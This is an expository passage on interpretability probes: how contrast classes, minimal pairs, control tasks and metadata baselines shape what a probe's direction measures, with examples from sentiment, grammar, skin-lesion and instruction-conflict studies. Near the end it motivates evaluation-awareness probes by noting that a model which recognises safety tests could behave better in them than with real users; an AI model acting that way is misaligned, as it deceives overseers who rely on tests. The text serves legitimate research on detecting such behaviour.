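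The same division applies to contrast classes. An absence contrast is privative, and a sibling contrast is equipollent. The last column of the table shows where an emotionally neutral text, such as a bus timetable, would score if the model had a separate axis for each feeling.

| Opposition | Sounds | Probe for "happy" | Score of a neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privative | z and s | Happy messages against comparable messages without happiness | About the same as the negatives |
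| Gradual | Vowels of "bit", "bet", "bat" | Delighted messages against mildly pleased ones | Below both sets |
| Equipollent | p and t | Happy messages against proud ones | Between the two sets |

A contrast between opposites, such as happy against sad, can be gradual or equipollent, depending on the model. If the model has a single mood scale, with happy at 1, neutral at 0 and sad at −1, the contrast is gradual, and happy minus sad points the same way as happy minus neutral. If happiness and sadness are separate features, the contrast is equipollent, with happy texts at (1, 0), sad ones at (0, 1) and neutral ones at (0, 0). Happy minus sad is then (1, −1) and happy minus neutral is (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.71 between them, and the happy-minus-neutral direction gives sad and neutral texts the same score. Researchers can therefore tell which kind of opposition they have by scoring a third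 set of texts that wasn't used in training. This check is useful because the contrast in the data may not be the one intended. Henry's moral-valence probe was meant to use a privative contrast, but many of its negative examples were morally bad.

Trubetzkoy's scheme excludes random contrasts, because he held that two things can form an opposition only if they have something in common. His example of two things that don't was an inkpot and free will, and cats and invoices have little more in common.

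### From words to sentences

Linguists also use minimal pairs of sentences, and since the 2010s researchers have used them to test language models on grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) became a standard collection of these pairs. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The test needs no trained classifier, which Warstadt and colleagues consider an advantage because a classifier may have learned the distinction from its own training data rather than from the model.

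BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, covering 12 areas of English grammar. A program generated the sentences from templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, because a model's probability for a sentence also depends on its length and how rare its words are. The program occasionally produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd. To check the labels, 20 people judged five pairs from each set. Their majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model tested at the time, scored 81.5%. A simple model that uses only sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%, and guessing would score 50%.

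Where possible, BLiMP tests the same rule by changing each of the two words in turn. One set changes the noun ("that chair", "that chairs") and another changes the word before it ("that chair", "those chair"). Crossing the changes is particularly useful for probes. If the positives all resemble "the cats sleep" and the negatives "the cats sleeps", a probe for agreement can succeed by detecting the final "s". Adding "the cat sleeps" to the positives and "the cat sleep" to the negatives makes every word form occur equally often in both classes. If an activation were only the sum of its words' features, the difference in means would then be zero, so any direction that remains must come from how the words combine.

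*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for often producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Leivada and co-authors (2024) objected to the minimal-pair method itself, arguing that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison is already unlike a person. They added that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

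Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, replied with a simple theory of where sentence probabilities come from. A speaker has a message *m* and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with a small probability ε. Approximately,

log P(good sentence) = log P(*m*)

log P(bad sentence) = log P(*m*) + log ε + a constant

Subtracting one sentence's log probability from the other's removes the effect of the message and leaves the effect of the grammatical error. This works, as in a difference in means, only if the two sentences express nearly the same message. For example, a model could reasonably give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

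Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. In the English pairs with human ratings, differences in probability also tracked differences in acceptability less closely as the meanings diverged, but the Chinese pairs showed no clear trend. When the researchers pooled the English sentences, no version of the probability score separated good sentences from bad ones with an AUROC above 0.75, even though the same models picked the right sentence in about 80% of pairs. Poor separation in the pooled data is therefore weak evidence that models lack grammar. A score can be informative within matched pairs and still rank unrelated inputs poorly, which is a problem for using a probe as a detector on ordinary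 text.

### What the successors found

Researchers have tried to make later collections less artificial and to cover languages other than English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) covers agreement in 101 languages, using pairs built from treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated for grammar. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 493 Romanian pairs written by linguists and 5,942 generated semi-automatically. Native speakers evaluated the first set in five experiments, and people validated the second.

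A minimal pair can still contain a shortcut, because the edit that creates it also changes which short word sequences the sentence contains. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) shows this with words such as "anymore", which need a negation or something similar: "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "She drinks milk anymore" isn't, at least in standard English. The paper tests 12 multilingual models on 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, made by editing real sentences. The best model, Gemma-3-27B, averaged 97.9%, but a 5-gram model, which uses only sequences of up to five words, still got 63.2% right. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs the 5-gram model solved and 87.7% on the rest. This gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and only 2.8 for the largest. Whether the 5-gram model solved a pair predicted the multilingual models' errors better than any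 other factor the paper examined.

Speakers of 17 of the languages then checked samples of the pairs. In 9.6% of their judgments, they said the pair lacked the intended contrast. The rate was 30% for English and 20% for German, where an edited sentence more often has another, grammatical reading. These rates may not reflect the whole collection, because two thirds of a typical sample were pairs that models had gotten most strongly right or wrong. Güven and colleagues corrected or discarded the faulty pairs. They also had to leave out conditionals, such as "if she ever drinks milk again", and comparisons, because these are hard to turn into minimal pairs.

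Researchers also use these pairs to look inside models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used BLiMP and similar collections to study seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, and its title states the main result. Güven and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jumelet and co-authors, who trained a probe to distinguish sentence contexts that allow words like "anymore" from contexts that don't. The probe also worked on words and kinds of context that it had not seen in training. A probe that had learned only one particular edit would probably have failed that test.

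### From testing to training

BLiMP tests a model with pairs that researchers wrote from scratch. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) starts from existing test examples instead. Experts, usually the people who had made the data set, changed each example slightly, in ways that usually changed the correct answer. If the task is to judge whether a caption fits a picture of two dogs, an expert might change "two dogs" in the caption to "three dogs". The original and its variants form a contrast set. Across ten data sets, models did worse on the variants than on the originals, by up to 25%. Shortcuts that work on a training set often work on an ordinary test set too, so a model can do well on the test without having learned the intended distinction.

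Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton applied the same idea to training data in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did badly on the other set. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both and were less sensitive to irrelevant features such as a film's genre.

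If every review of a horror film appears in both a positive and a negative version, "horror" cancels in the difference in means. Matched negatives for probes that detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text that a model reads) follow the same principle.

Anything relevant that the editors left unchanged also cancels. Suppose an editor changes "brilliant" to "dreadful" but keeps "I have already seen it twice". Seeing a film twice is good evidence that someone liked it, but the sentence appears in both versions and so contributes nothing to the direction. The probe measures only the part of sentiment that editors thought to change, which is narrower than what it would have learned from ordinary reviews, though it may be cleaner.

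### Where minimal pairs run out

A minimal pair controls only for what its two members share. One of BLiMP's pairs contrasts "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over". The sentences differ in one word, but "clearly" and "ever" also differ in meaning and frequency. If "ever" is always in the unacceptable sentence, its meaning remains part of the probe's direction, no matter how many different subjects the pairs use.

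A sentence can also have more than one minimal pair. "The moon emerge" becomes grammatical if one changes the verb ("The moon emerges") or the noun ("The moons emerge"), and both count as minimal pairs under Hu and colleagues' definition. GPT-2 fails on the second pair, assigning "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical sentence, presumably because people rarely write about several moons. The choice is even wider for a probe. "She was happy" is one word away from "She was sad", "She was proud", "She was tired" and "She was unhappy". These minimal edits include an opposite contrast, a sibling contrast and others that are harder to classify.

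Some concepts have no obvious counterpart. Deleting "cat" from "The cat slept" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so another word has to replace it. "The dog slept" gives a sibling contrast. "The animal slept" comes closer to an absence contrast, but both sentences are still about an animal, and an unspecified animal may well be a cat.

Deception is harder to isolate with a minimal pair because it depends on what a speaker knows and intends. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that a car's brakes are fine when they aren't. The seller knows about the fault in one version but not in the other. The spoken sentence and the state of the brakes are the same in both, so this pair isolates the seller's knowledge. A second pair could isolate whether the statement is true by having the brakes work in one version and fail in the other, with the seller aware of their condition in both. A third could remove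 the intent to deceive by making one version a scene in a play. Probes trained on each kind of pair may learn different directions. Many studies of deception start from pairs of true and false statements, which don't vary the speaker's knowledge or intent.

### What a score is compared with

Researchers also use "baseline" to mean the number against which they judge a probe's score. They use that number to judge how much the score shows, but what the probe's direction means depends on the negative set. A cat probe trained against random nouns could beat every score baseline in the rest of this section and still be mostly an animal probe.

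Guessing is the simplest baseline for a probe's score, but it is often far too easy to beat. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. These probes reached 97% accuracy on the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. But most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by recognising each word and memorising its label.

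Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise. They randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels follow no rule, the probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

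| Activations | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural-network probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points higher on the control task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking its hidden layer raised its selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. The linear probe is more selective, but it still memorised enough to get 71% of the arbitrary labels right.

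The last row shows another common baseline, a network that receives ELMo's basic word vectors but combines them with random weights, so it has learned nothing about how words work in context. A linear probe on this network came within 0.3 points of one on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer added almost nothing about parts of speech. But the probe on the untrained network did about 10 points better on the control task, which suggests that it relied more on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the second layer had to use something that ELMo had learned.

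### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea behind selectivity. They argued that the most accurate probe is the best one for measuring how much information activations contain about parts of speech, since a weaker probe underestimates the amount. They saw no reason to penalise memorising, which is part of knowing a language. But by this measure, a model's activations for a sentence can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does, because they are a function of that sentence. If different sentences always give different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence, whether or not the model has learned any grammar.

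Pimentel and colleagues therefore used a baseline that gives the probe poorer inputs instead of random labels. Each word gets a fixed vector that ignores context, so the difference in information shows what context adds. For parts of speech, the language model BERT beat the fixed vectors in only five of 11 languages, and by less than 9% each time. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in all 11, but by at most 12%. They acknowledge that many researchers really want to know how easily a probe can extract information, and that nobody had defined that ease properly.

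In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) calculate how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The message is shorter when the labels follow a simple rule than when the probe has to memorise thousands of exceptions. On ELMo's first layer, their probe got 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, which uses random labels, but the real labels needed about 85,000 bits and the random ones about 470,000. On the layer below, which has no context, accuracy was higher on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real labels still needed fewer bits.

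*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks measure the probe alone. Its probe, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on the random labels. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same study suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on which word is present, and the activations encode that, even though the labels were supposed to be unrelated to the activations. Good performance on a control task therefore reflects both the model and the probe.

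*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a standard check and takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation encodes the target property. That conclusion is too strong if the negatives were badly chosen. High selectivity shows that a probe found something more regular than arbitrary labels, but a probe that detects "animal" instead of the intended concept can also meet that standard.

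A control is more informative when it targets the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

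### The metadata baseline

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a well-chosen baseline can change the interpretation of a probe's score. The study used 41 conflicts between a developer's instructions, given in the system prompt, and a user's request. In one, the system prompt calls for plain English and the user asks for JSON, a data format. The researchers also swapped the two sides and varied the task and wording. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which instruction it would follow.

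The best probe on Llama reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes and guessing gives 0.5. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained a classifier without activations, using only metadata: which conflict it was, how each side had worded its instruction, and which side had made which demand. This classifier reached 0.80, because the model follows the system prompt much more often in some kinds of conflict than in others. The probe therefore beats guessing by 47 points but the metadata classifier by only 17.

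A shuffled-label control would not have revealed this. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues shuffled the outcomes, accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498, which rules out a leak in the testing procedure. But shuffling also breaks the link between the type of conflict and the outcome, so it can't show how much of the original score comes from that link.

The metadata baseline is even more revealing for the simplest probe, the difference in means.

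| Model | Best probe | Difference in means | Metadata only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

A difference in means with an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.81 is fairly good compared with random guessing, but it does only about as well as a prediction based on the type of conflict alone, without any information from inside the model. The best probe, which also accounts for the spread within the two sets, clearly does better than that prediction.

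Even 17 points may overstate what the best probe adds. The metadata classifier adds up separate weights for each conflict, wording and direction, so it can't represent a preference specific to one conflict, such as a model's tendency to write English when the choice is English or Chinese, nearly always and whichever side asks for it. A classifier that allowed for combinations of these features might score above 0.80. The probes also seem to depend on the category of conflict. On Qwen, they averaged 0.68 on the category they were trained on and 0.50, no better than guessing, on other categories. On gpt-oss, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56.

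Researchers can also control for the type of conflict through the choice of contrast class, by comparing system wins with user wins within a single conflict. The probe then can't use the type to separate them, because it is the same on both sides. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained four such probes on Llama, one per conflict, and steered the model with the average of their directions. The share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the outcomes across all four conflicts raised it to only 16%. The type of conflict may not fully explain this difference, since a logistic-regression probe trained on all the conflicts together pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. The researchers attribute this to the conflicts with the largest differences in activation, which they say dominated that probe.

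## Experiments that keep the examples and change the comparison set

Replacing a probe's contrast class changes the difference in means by exactly the gap between the mean of the old negatives and the mean of the new ones. That follows from algebra, but how large the gap is in a real network, and whether a researcher would notice it, has to be tested. The direct test is to train two probes on the same positives but different negatives and compare the results.

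Nicolson and colleagues cite an early study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* by Ramaswamy and co-authors (2023), as evidence that concept activation vectors (CAVs) are sensitive to the data used to derive them, but they note that the study changed more than just the negative set.

### How far the direction moves by chance

Two probes trained on the same positives but different random samples of negatives will differ a little. Changing the contrast class is informative only if it moves the probe's direction further than this resampling does. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau measured the variation from resampling. They kept the concept examples fixed and retrained the probes with fresh random negatives for image classifiers (with concepts such as "striped"), a network that predicts income from census data ("male" and "female") and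 a film-review classifier (sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives).

They proved that, for logistic regression, the sum of the variances of the vector's coordinates eventually falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of negatives. The experimental results roughly matched this, although with logistic regression on images the variance rose at first and started to fall only after about 200 negatives.

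The effect on cosines can be large. Suppose that with 50 negatives the variance equals the squared length of the average vector. Two probes from separate draws then have a cosine of about 0.5, which rises to about 0.91 with 500 negatives and 0.99 with 5,000. If a researcher with 50 negatives per probe found a cosine of 0.5 between a random contrast and an absence contrast, sampling noise could explain the whole difference.

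The effect on each photograph becomes steadier as *N* grows, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that scores from the concept test, such as the share of zebra photographs that respond positively to the "striped" vector, often don't. They suggest that some photographs are borderline, so a tiny change in the vector is enough to turn a small increase into a small decrease. They recommend averaging many runs of modest size for the test, and using one large negative set when the vector itself matters, as in steering.

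Neither remedy addresses what kind of negatives to use, and even "random" negatives can mean different things. Schnoor and colleagues trained a vector for "blue" against images of pure noise, so the vector presumably also captured whatever else distinguishes the blue examples from noise.

### Skin lesions against random and "absent" images

Nicolson and colleagues encountered the question while reproducing another team's use of CAVs in skin-cancer diagnosis. They further trained ResNet50, an image network originally trained on everyday photographs, to recognise melanoma, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91. They took their concepts from derm7pt, a collection of skin-lesion images that experts had labelled for 12 clinical concepts. The label for blood vessels, for example, records whether a lesion's "vascular structures" are regular, irregular or absent.

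The researchers used 70 images per concept and 30 random negative sets, which gave 30 vectors for each concept. These vectors recognised the medical concepts in new images with only 50% to 65% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the random negatives with images that the experts had labelled "absent" for the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. Vectors for simpler things that might mislead the network, such as a ruler or dark corners, reached 80% to 90%.

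The absence contrast gave higher accuracy, but the cosines between concept vectors were a reason to doubt that it was the better choice. With "absent" negatives, the vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the vector for its opposite, irregular vascular structures, and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept's vector. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the two vectors were similar because they shared a negative set, and concluded that the vectors didn't represent the concepts in their labels.

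Shared negatives could produce this similarity in two ways. Regular and irregular vessels are both vessels, and the "absent" images have none, so both vectors should include "has visible vessels", just as cat minus random and dog minus random both include "animal". In that case the vectors measure something sensible, but "regular vascular structures" is a misleading name for it. The similarity could also come from chance, because anything accidentally unusual about the shared negative images ends up in both vectors. When the vectors are differences in means between equally large samples with no real difference, this alone produces a cosine of about 0.5. The accuracies were low enough that noise could be a large part of these vectors. Training the two vectors on separate halves of the "absent" images would distinguish the explanations, because only the similarity due to real vessels would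 remain.

For many medical concepts, the concept test scores were similar with either kind of negative and consistent across layers. The irregular concepts had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. A researcher who looked only at these scores would have found them reassuring.

But the test records only whether each image's melanoma score goes up or down. If every image's score rises fastest in the direction (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise it, although they are perpendicular. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two vectors represent the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues trusted neither set of medical vectors, because one was inaccurate and the other seemed to represent the wrong concepts.

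### Opposites, neutral sentences and absences

Researchers can control a swap more tightly with text, because they can write the negatives to fit the comparison they want. For *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts: sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression. On the topic of films, the positive sentence calls a film "wonderfully engaging". The negative calls the film "painfully dull", mentions watching it in the evening, or says that the speaker had no strong feelings about it.

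For each contrast class, they computed a difference in means on some of the topics and measured how well it fitted the difference for the same contrast on held-out topics. The fit is the average squared cosine between the two differences, so 100% means they lie along the same line and 25% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5. The table gives the range over two Gemma-2 models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and shows OLMo-3-7B separately because its results were often different.

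| Fixed positives | Negatives | Fit in four models | Fit in OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | Flourishing | 20–34% | 21% |
| Depressed | Functioning as usual | 30–46% | 16% |
| Depressed | Symptom explicitly denied | 68–89% | 29% |
| Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment | 22–41% | 19% |
| Positive sentiment | Plain description | 37–66% | 11% |
| Positive sentiment | No strong feelings | 76–93% | 17% |
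| Left-wing policy | Right-wing policy | 6–33% | 2% |
| Left-wing policy | Plain description | 57–65% | 60% |
| Left-wing policy | Undecided | 57–64% | 59% |

Within each concept, the positives stay the same, but changing the negatives often changes the fit by a factor of two or more. For depression in Llama, the fit rises from 23% against flourishing to 80% against explicit denial. With only 24 topics, the 95% intervals are wide (8–55% and 63–95%), but they don't overlap. Functioning as usual and denying the symptom are both ways of not being depressed, yet their fits in Llama are 35% and 80%, so "absence" covers more than one contrast class.

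A high fit means that a contrast points the same way from topic to topic, but not that the direction measures depression well, because each contrast class was tested on new examples of itself. Repeated wording could also produce a high fit. For example, the denial for hobbies is that they "have not lost their ordinary appeal". If other topics use similar phrasing, part of the direction may represent the word "not".

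The political results raise a similar doubt. Left-wing views on health insurance and on other policies may have little in common except being left-wing, which could explain why left against right fits poorly. Left against undecided fits much better, but left-wing and undecided sentences also differ in whether the speaker takes a side. A probe trained on them might give a firm right-wing opinion a high "left-wing" score.

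Another experiment by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggests that the directions aren't interchangeable. They moved activations the same distance along an opposite-contrast direction and along an absence-contrast direction, then measured the effect with a fixed classifier that distinguishes the two poles, such as positive and negative sentiment. Averaged over the models and concepts, the opposite-contrast direction shifted the classifier's output by 0.29 standardised units and the absence-contrast direction shifted it by 0.055. The classifier's training on the two poles favours the opposite contrast, but a fivefold difference is large for two directions that people might give the same name.

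The pairs for moral valence, causation and deception in Henry's data set accidentally contain opposite contrasts. A human check of 180 sentence pairs, with 540 ratings from 31 people, revealed them. For moral valence, none of the ten sampled pairs had two raters who judged it sound.

Standard checks on the probes would not have revealed the problem. Henry tested the directions by deleting them from the models' activations, which reduced the separation between positives and negatives by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random directions. A companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), reports that the directions from the faulty pairs also have causal effects. Leaving out the three concepts didn't change Henry's main result, that probes read after a concept's direction had settled were more precise in 69.2% of cases.

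None of the three concepts had a second, neutral set of negatives, so this isn't a true swap and can't show how far neutral negatives would have moved the direction.

### Correct answers that the model does and doesn't prefer

A good language model usually gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so a probe trained to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones is largely also trained to distinguish probable answers from improbable ones. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated correctness from probability by choosing which pairs of answers to train on.

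They call the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer an "answer basin", and the total probability of those continuations the basin's mass. For multiple-choice questions, they estimated the mass from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters. They averaged over different assignments of letters to answers to cancel any preference for a particular letter, such as "A".

The experiment then used two training sets in which the correct answer was always the positive example. The aligned set contained pairs in which the model most strongly preferred the correct answer, and the conflict set contained pairs in which it most strongly preferred the wrong one. Each probe read the activation at the last token of an answer. On new questions, it scored every option and picked the one with the highest score. The baseline picked the answer with the highest average log probability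 per token.

The study tested two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma-3 models on science questions from ARC-Challenge, social-bias questions from BBQ and safety questions from SafetyBench. In all 12 combinations of model and data set, the aligned probe picked the correct answer more often than the baseline did, and the conflict probe picked it less often.

A two-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose correct answers are 1 higher than wrong ones on a "correct" axis in both training sets. On a "preferred" axis, they are 3 higher in the aligned set and 3 lower in the conflict set. The differences in means are then (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8. The probe trained on the conflict set mostly gives lower scores to answers the model prefers, even though all its training labels were accurate.

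Yu and colleagues also trained probes without any correct answers. For each of 100 questions, they paired the most probable wrong answer with the least probable one, and trained the probes to recognise the more probable of the two. These probes still picked correct answers on new questions more often than the baseline did.

| Model | ARC-Challenge: baseline | ARC-Challenge: wrong-only probe | SafetyBench: baseline | SafetyBench: wrong-only probe |
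|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the directions researchers label as correctness, safety or bias follow the model's own answer probabilities. Such a probe finds correct answers when the model already gives them high probability. This conclusion is a specific form of the proxy view. The best evidence for it comes from the probes trained only on wrong answers, because they had no difference in correctness to learn.

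However, the baseline makes the result look stronger than it is. It scores each answer's text separately, without showing the model the other options. The masses used in training come from the option letters, with all the options in view, and the model's letter choices may well be right more than 50% of the time. A probe that recovered those choices from the activations would beat the baseline without adding any information to the model's ordinary answers. A probe can also fall below the baseline and still beat chance. Guessing on ARC-Challenge gives 25%, so a conflict probe for Qwen2.5-7B could score 40% and still be below the baseline.

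The two training sets also differ in their positive examples, although the labels stayed fixed. Questions on which a model strongly prefers a wrong answer are probably harder or more misleading than those it gets right, and their correct answers are different sentences. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the comparison less well than changing only the negatives would.

It is also unclear what "preferred" means here, since a model may give an answer a high probability because it represents that answer as true. In that case, the wrong-only probe would have learned to detect what seems true to the model, and many researchers would accept it as a kind of truth probe. The experiment separates the model's preferences from the answer key, but not from what the model represents as true. That would require cases in which a model gives an answer it represents as false.

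The reversal is weaker when the model works out its answer in writing. For GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Yu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per question from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used each probe to pick one. The aligned probe picked a correct solution on 78.7% of the 188 test questions and the conflict probe on 70.7%, a difference of 15 questions. A probe that had learned to favour improbable answers should have done much worse than 70.7%, unless most test questions had few wrong solutions to choose from. In a separate GSM8K comparison with the four main models, aligned training always did better than conflict training, but for Gemma-3-4B even the conflict probe beat the baseline.

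### One steering vector with opposite effects

Yu and colleagues then tested whether a correctness direction changes what a model answers. They averaged the correct-minus-wrong differences over 100 BBQ questions and 300 SafetyBench questions on which Gemma-3-4B already preferred the correct answer. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations. This shifted the model's preference towards the correct answer on new questions where it already preferred that answer, but towards the wrong answer on questions where it initially preferred the wrong one.

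A vector that strengthened whatever the model already favoured would behave this way. Other correctness vectors might not. This one was built entirely from questions on which the correct answers were also the preferred ones, so it was bound to include preference. A vector built from equal numbers of aligned and conflict pairs would be a harder test, because much of the preference should cancel. The steering result also comes from only one model.

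They also compared the vectors from the two training sets, averaging 80 pairs from each for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. In a two-dimensional plot, the aligned and conflict vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The plot's axes come from a principal component analysis of both sets of differences, which tends to lose what the two sets share because it normally subtracts their average.

The drawing can therefore exaggerate the opposition. Suppose the vectors are (3, 4) and (−3, 4), where the second number is a shared "correct" component. A projection that keeps only the first axis shows two exactly opposite arrows, but the cosine between the full vectors is +0.28. The cosine in the full activation space would show whether the vectors are opposed. The probes' different choices on new questions are better evidence that the training sets produced different directions.

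The size of the preference mattered as well as its sign. Pairs with a larger gap in probability gave longer and more consistent differences, which produced a longer steering vector with a stronger effect. When Yu and colleagues gave the vectors equal lengths, much of the difference in strength disappeared. So one contrast class may produce a stronger steering vector than another simply because its examples lie further apart.

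### Which direction the model uses

Swapping the contrast class can show that two classes give different directions, but not which direction, if either, the model uses. Suppose a network's output depends on its activations along only one direction, *u*. Moving the activations along any vector that has a positive cosine with *u* shifts the output the same way, so vectors with different meanings can all pass a concept test or work for steering. Deleting a direction has the same weakness, because it also removes part of any other direction that overlaps with it.

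Comparing the sizes of the effects is more informative, provided that the vectors have equal lengths, because *u* itself then has the largest effect. Even so, the better of two candidates may only be closer to *u* than the other. In the two-feature example, a model that used only "preferred", the direction (0, 1), would respond strongly to the aligned vector (1, 3) and in the opposite way to the conflict vector (1, −3). A researcher who tested only those two would probably choose the aligned vector, which is not the direction the model uses, and call it "correctness".

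Agreement between probes trained against different contrast classes can also mislead. A cat probe trained against bridges will probably agree closely with one trained against invoices, because both mostly measure "animal". If probes trained against dogs, lions and bridges all ranked new sentences in the same order, that would be much better evidence of a common "cat" direction, because those negatives share different things with cats.

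## Experiments that separate the concept from what usually accompanies it

A confound is a feature that accompanies a concept in the training data and that a probe can use instead of the concept. Replacing the whole contrast class changes many features at once, so it rarely reveals which of them a probe relied on. To find out, researchers have to separate the concept from one suspected confound and keep everything else as constant as they can.

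Some probes, for example, are meant to measure evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability worries developers because a model that recognises safety tests could behave better in them than it does with real users. Researchers usually train the probe to distinguish public benchmark questions from messages that people sent to a chatbot. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, often with four lettered options, and chat messages don't. The probe can therefore separate the two sets by detecting the layout, even on new prompts from the same sources.

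### Crossing and matching

Suppose a model has two features. "Test" is 1 if the prompt belongs to a test and 0 otherwise, and "layout" is 3 if the prompt is laid out like a benchmark question and 0 otherwise. The table shows how four kinds of prompt score on two directions.

| Prompt | Position | Usual contrast: (1, 3) | Crossed contrast: (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
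| Test in chat style | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Chat message in benchmark layout | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |
| Chat message | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The usual contrast subtracts the last row from the first. With a cut-off of 5, halfway between their values, the probe labels a reformatted chat message as a test and misses a test written in chat style.

One remedy is to train on equal numbers of all four combinations of the two factors. Both classes then have an average layout of 1.5, so the difference in means is (1, 0).

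Crossing the concept with the layout requires tests that don't use the benchmark layout, and these may be hard to find. The other remedy is to add matched negatives, which share the confound with the positives but lack the concept. In this case, they would be chat messages in the benchmark layout.

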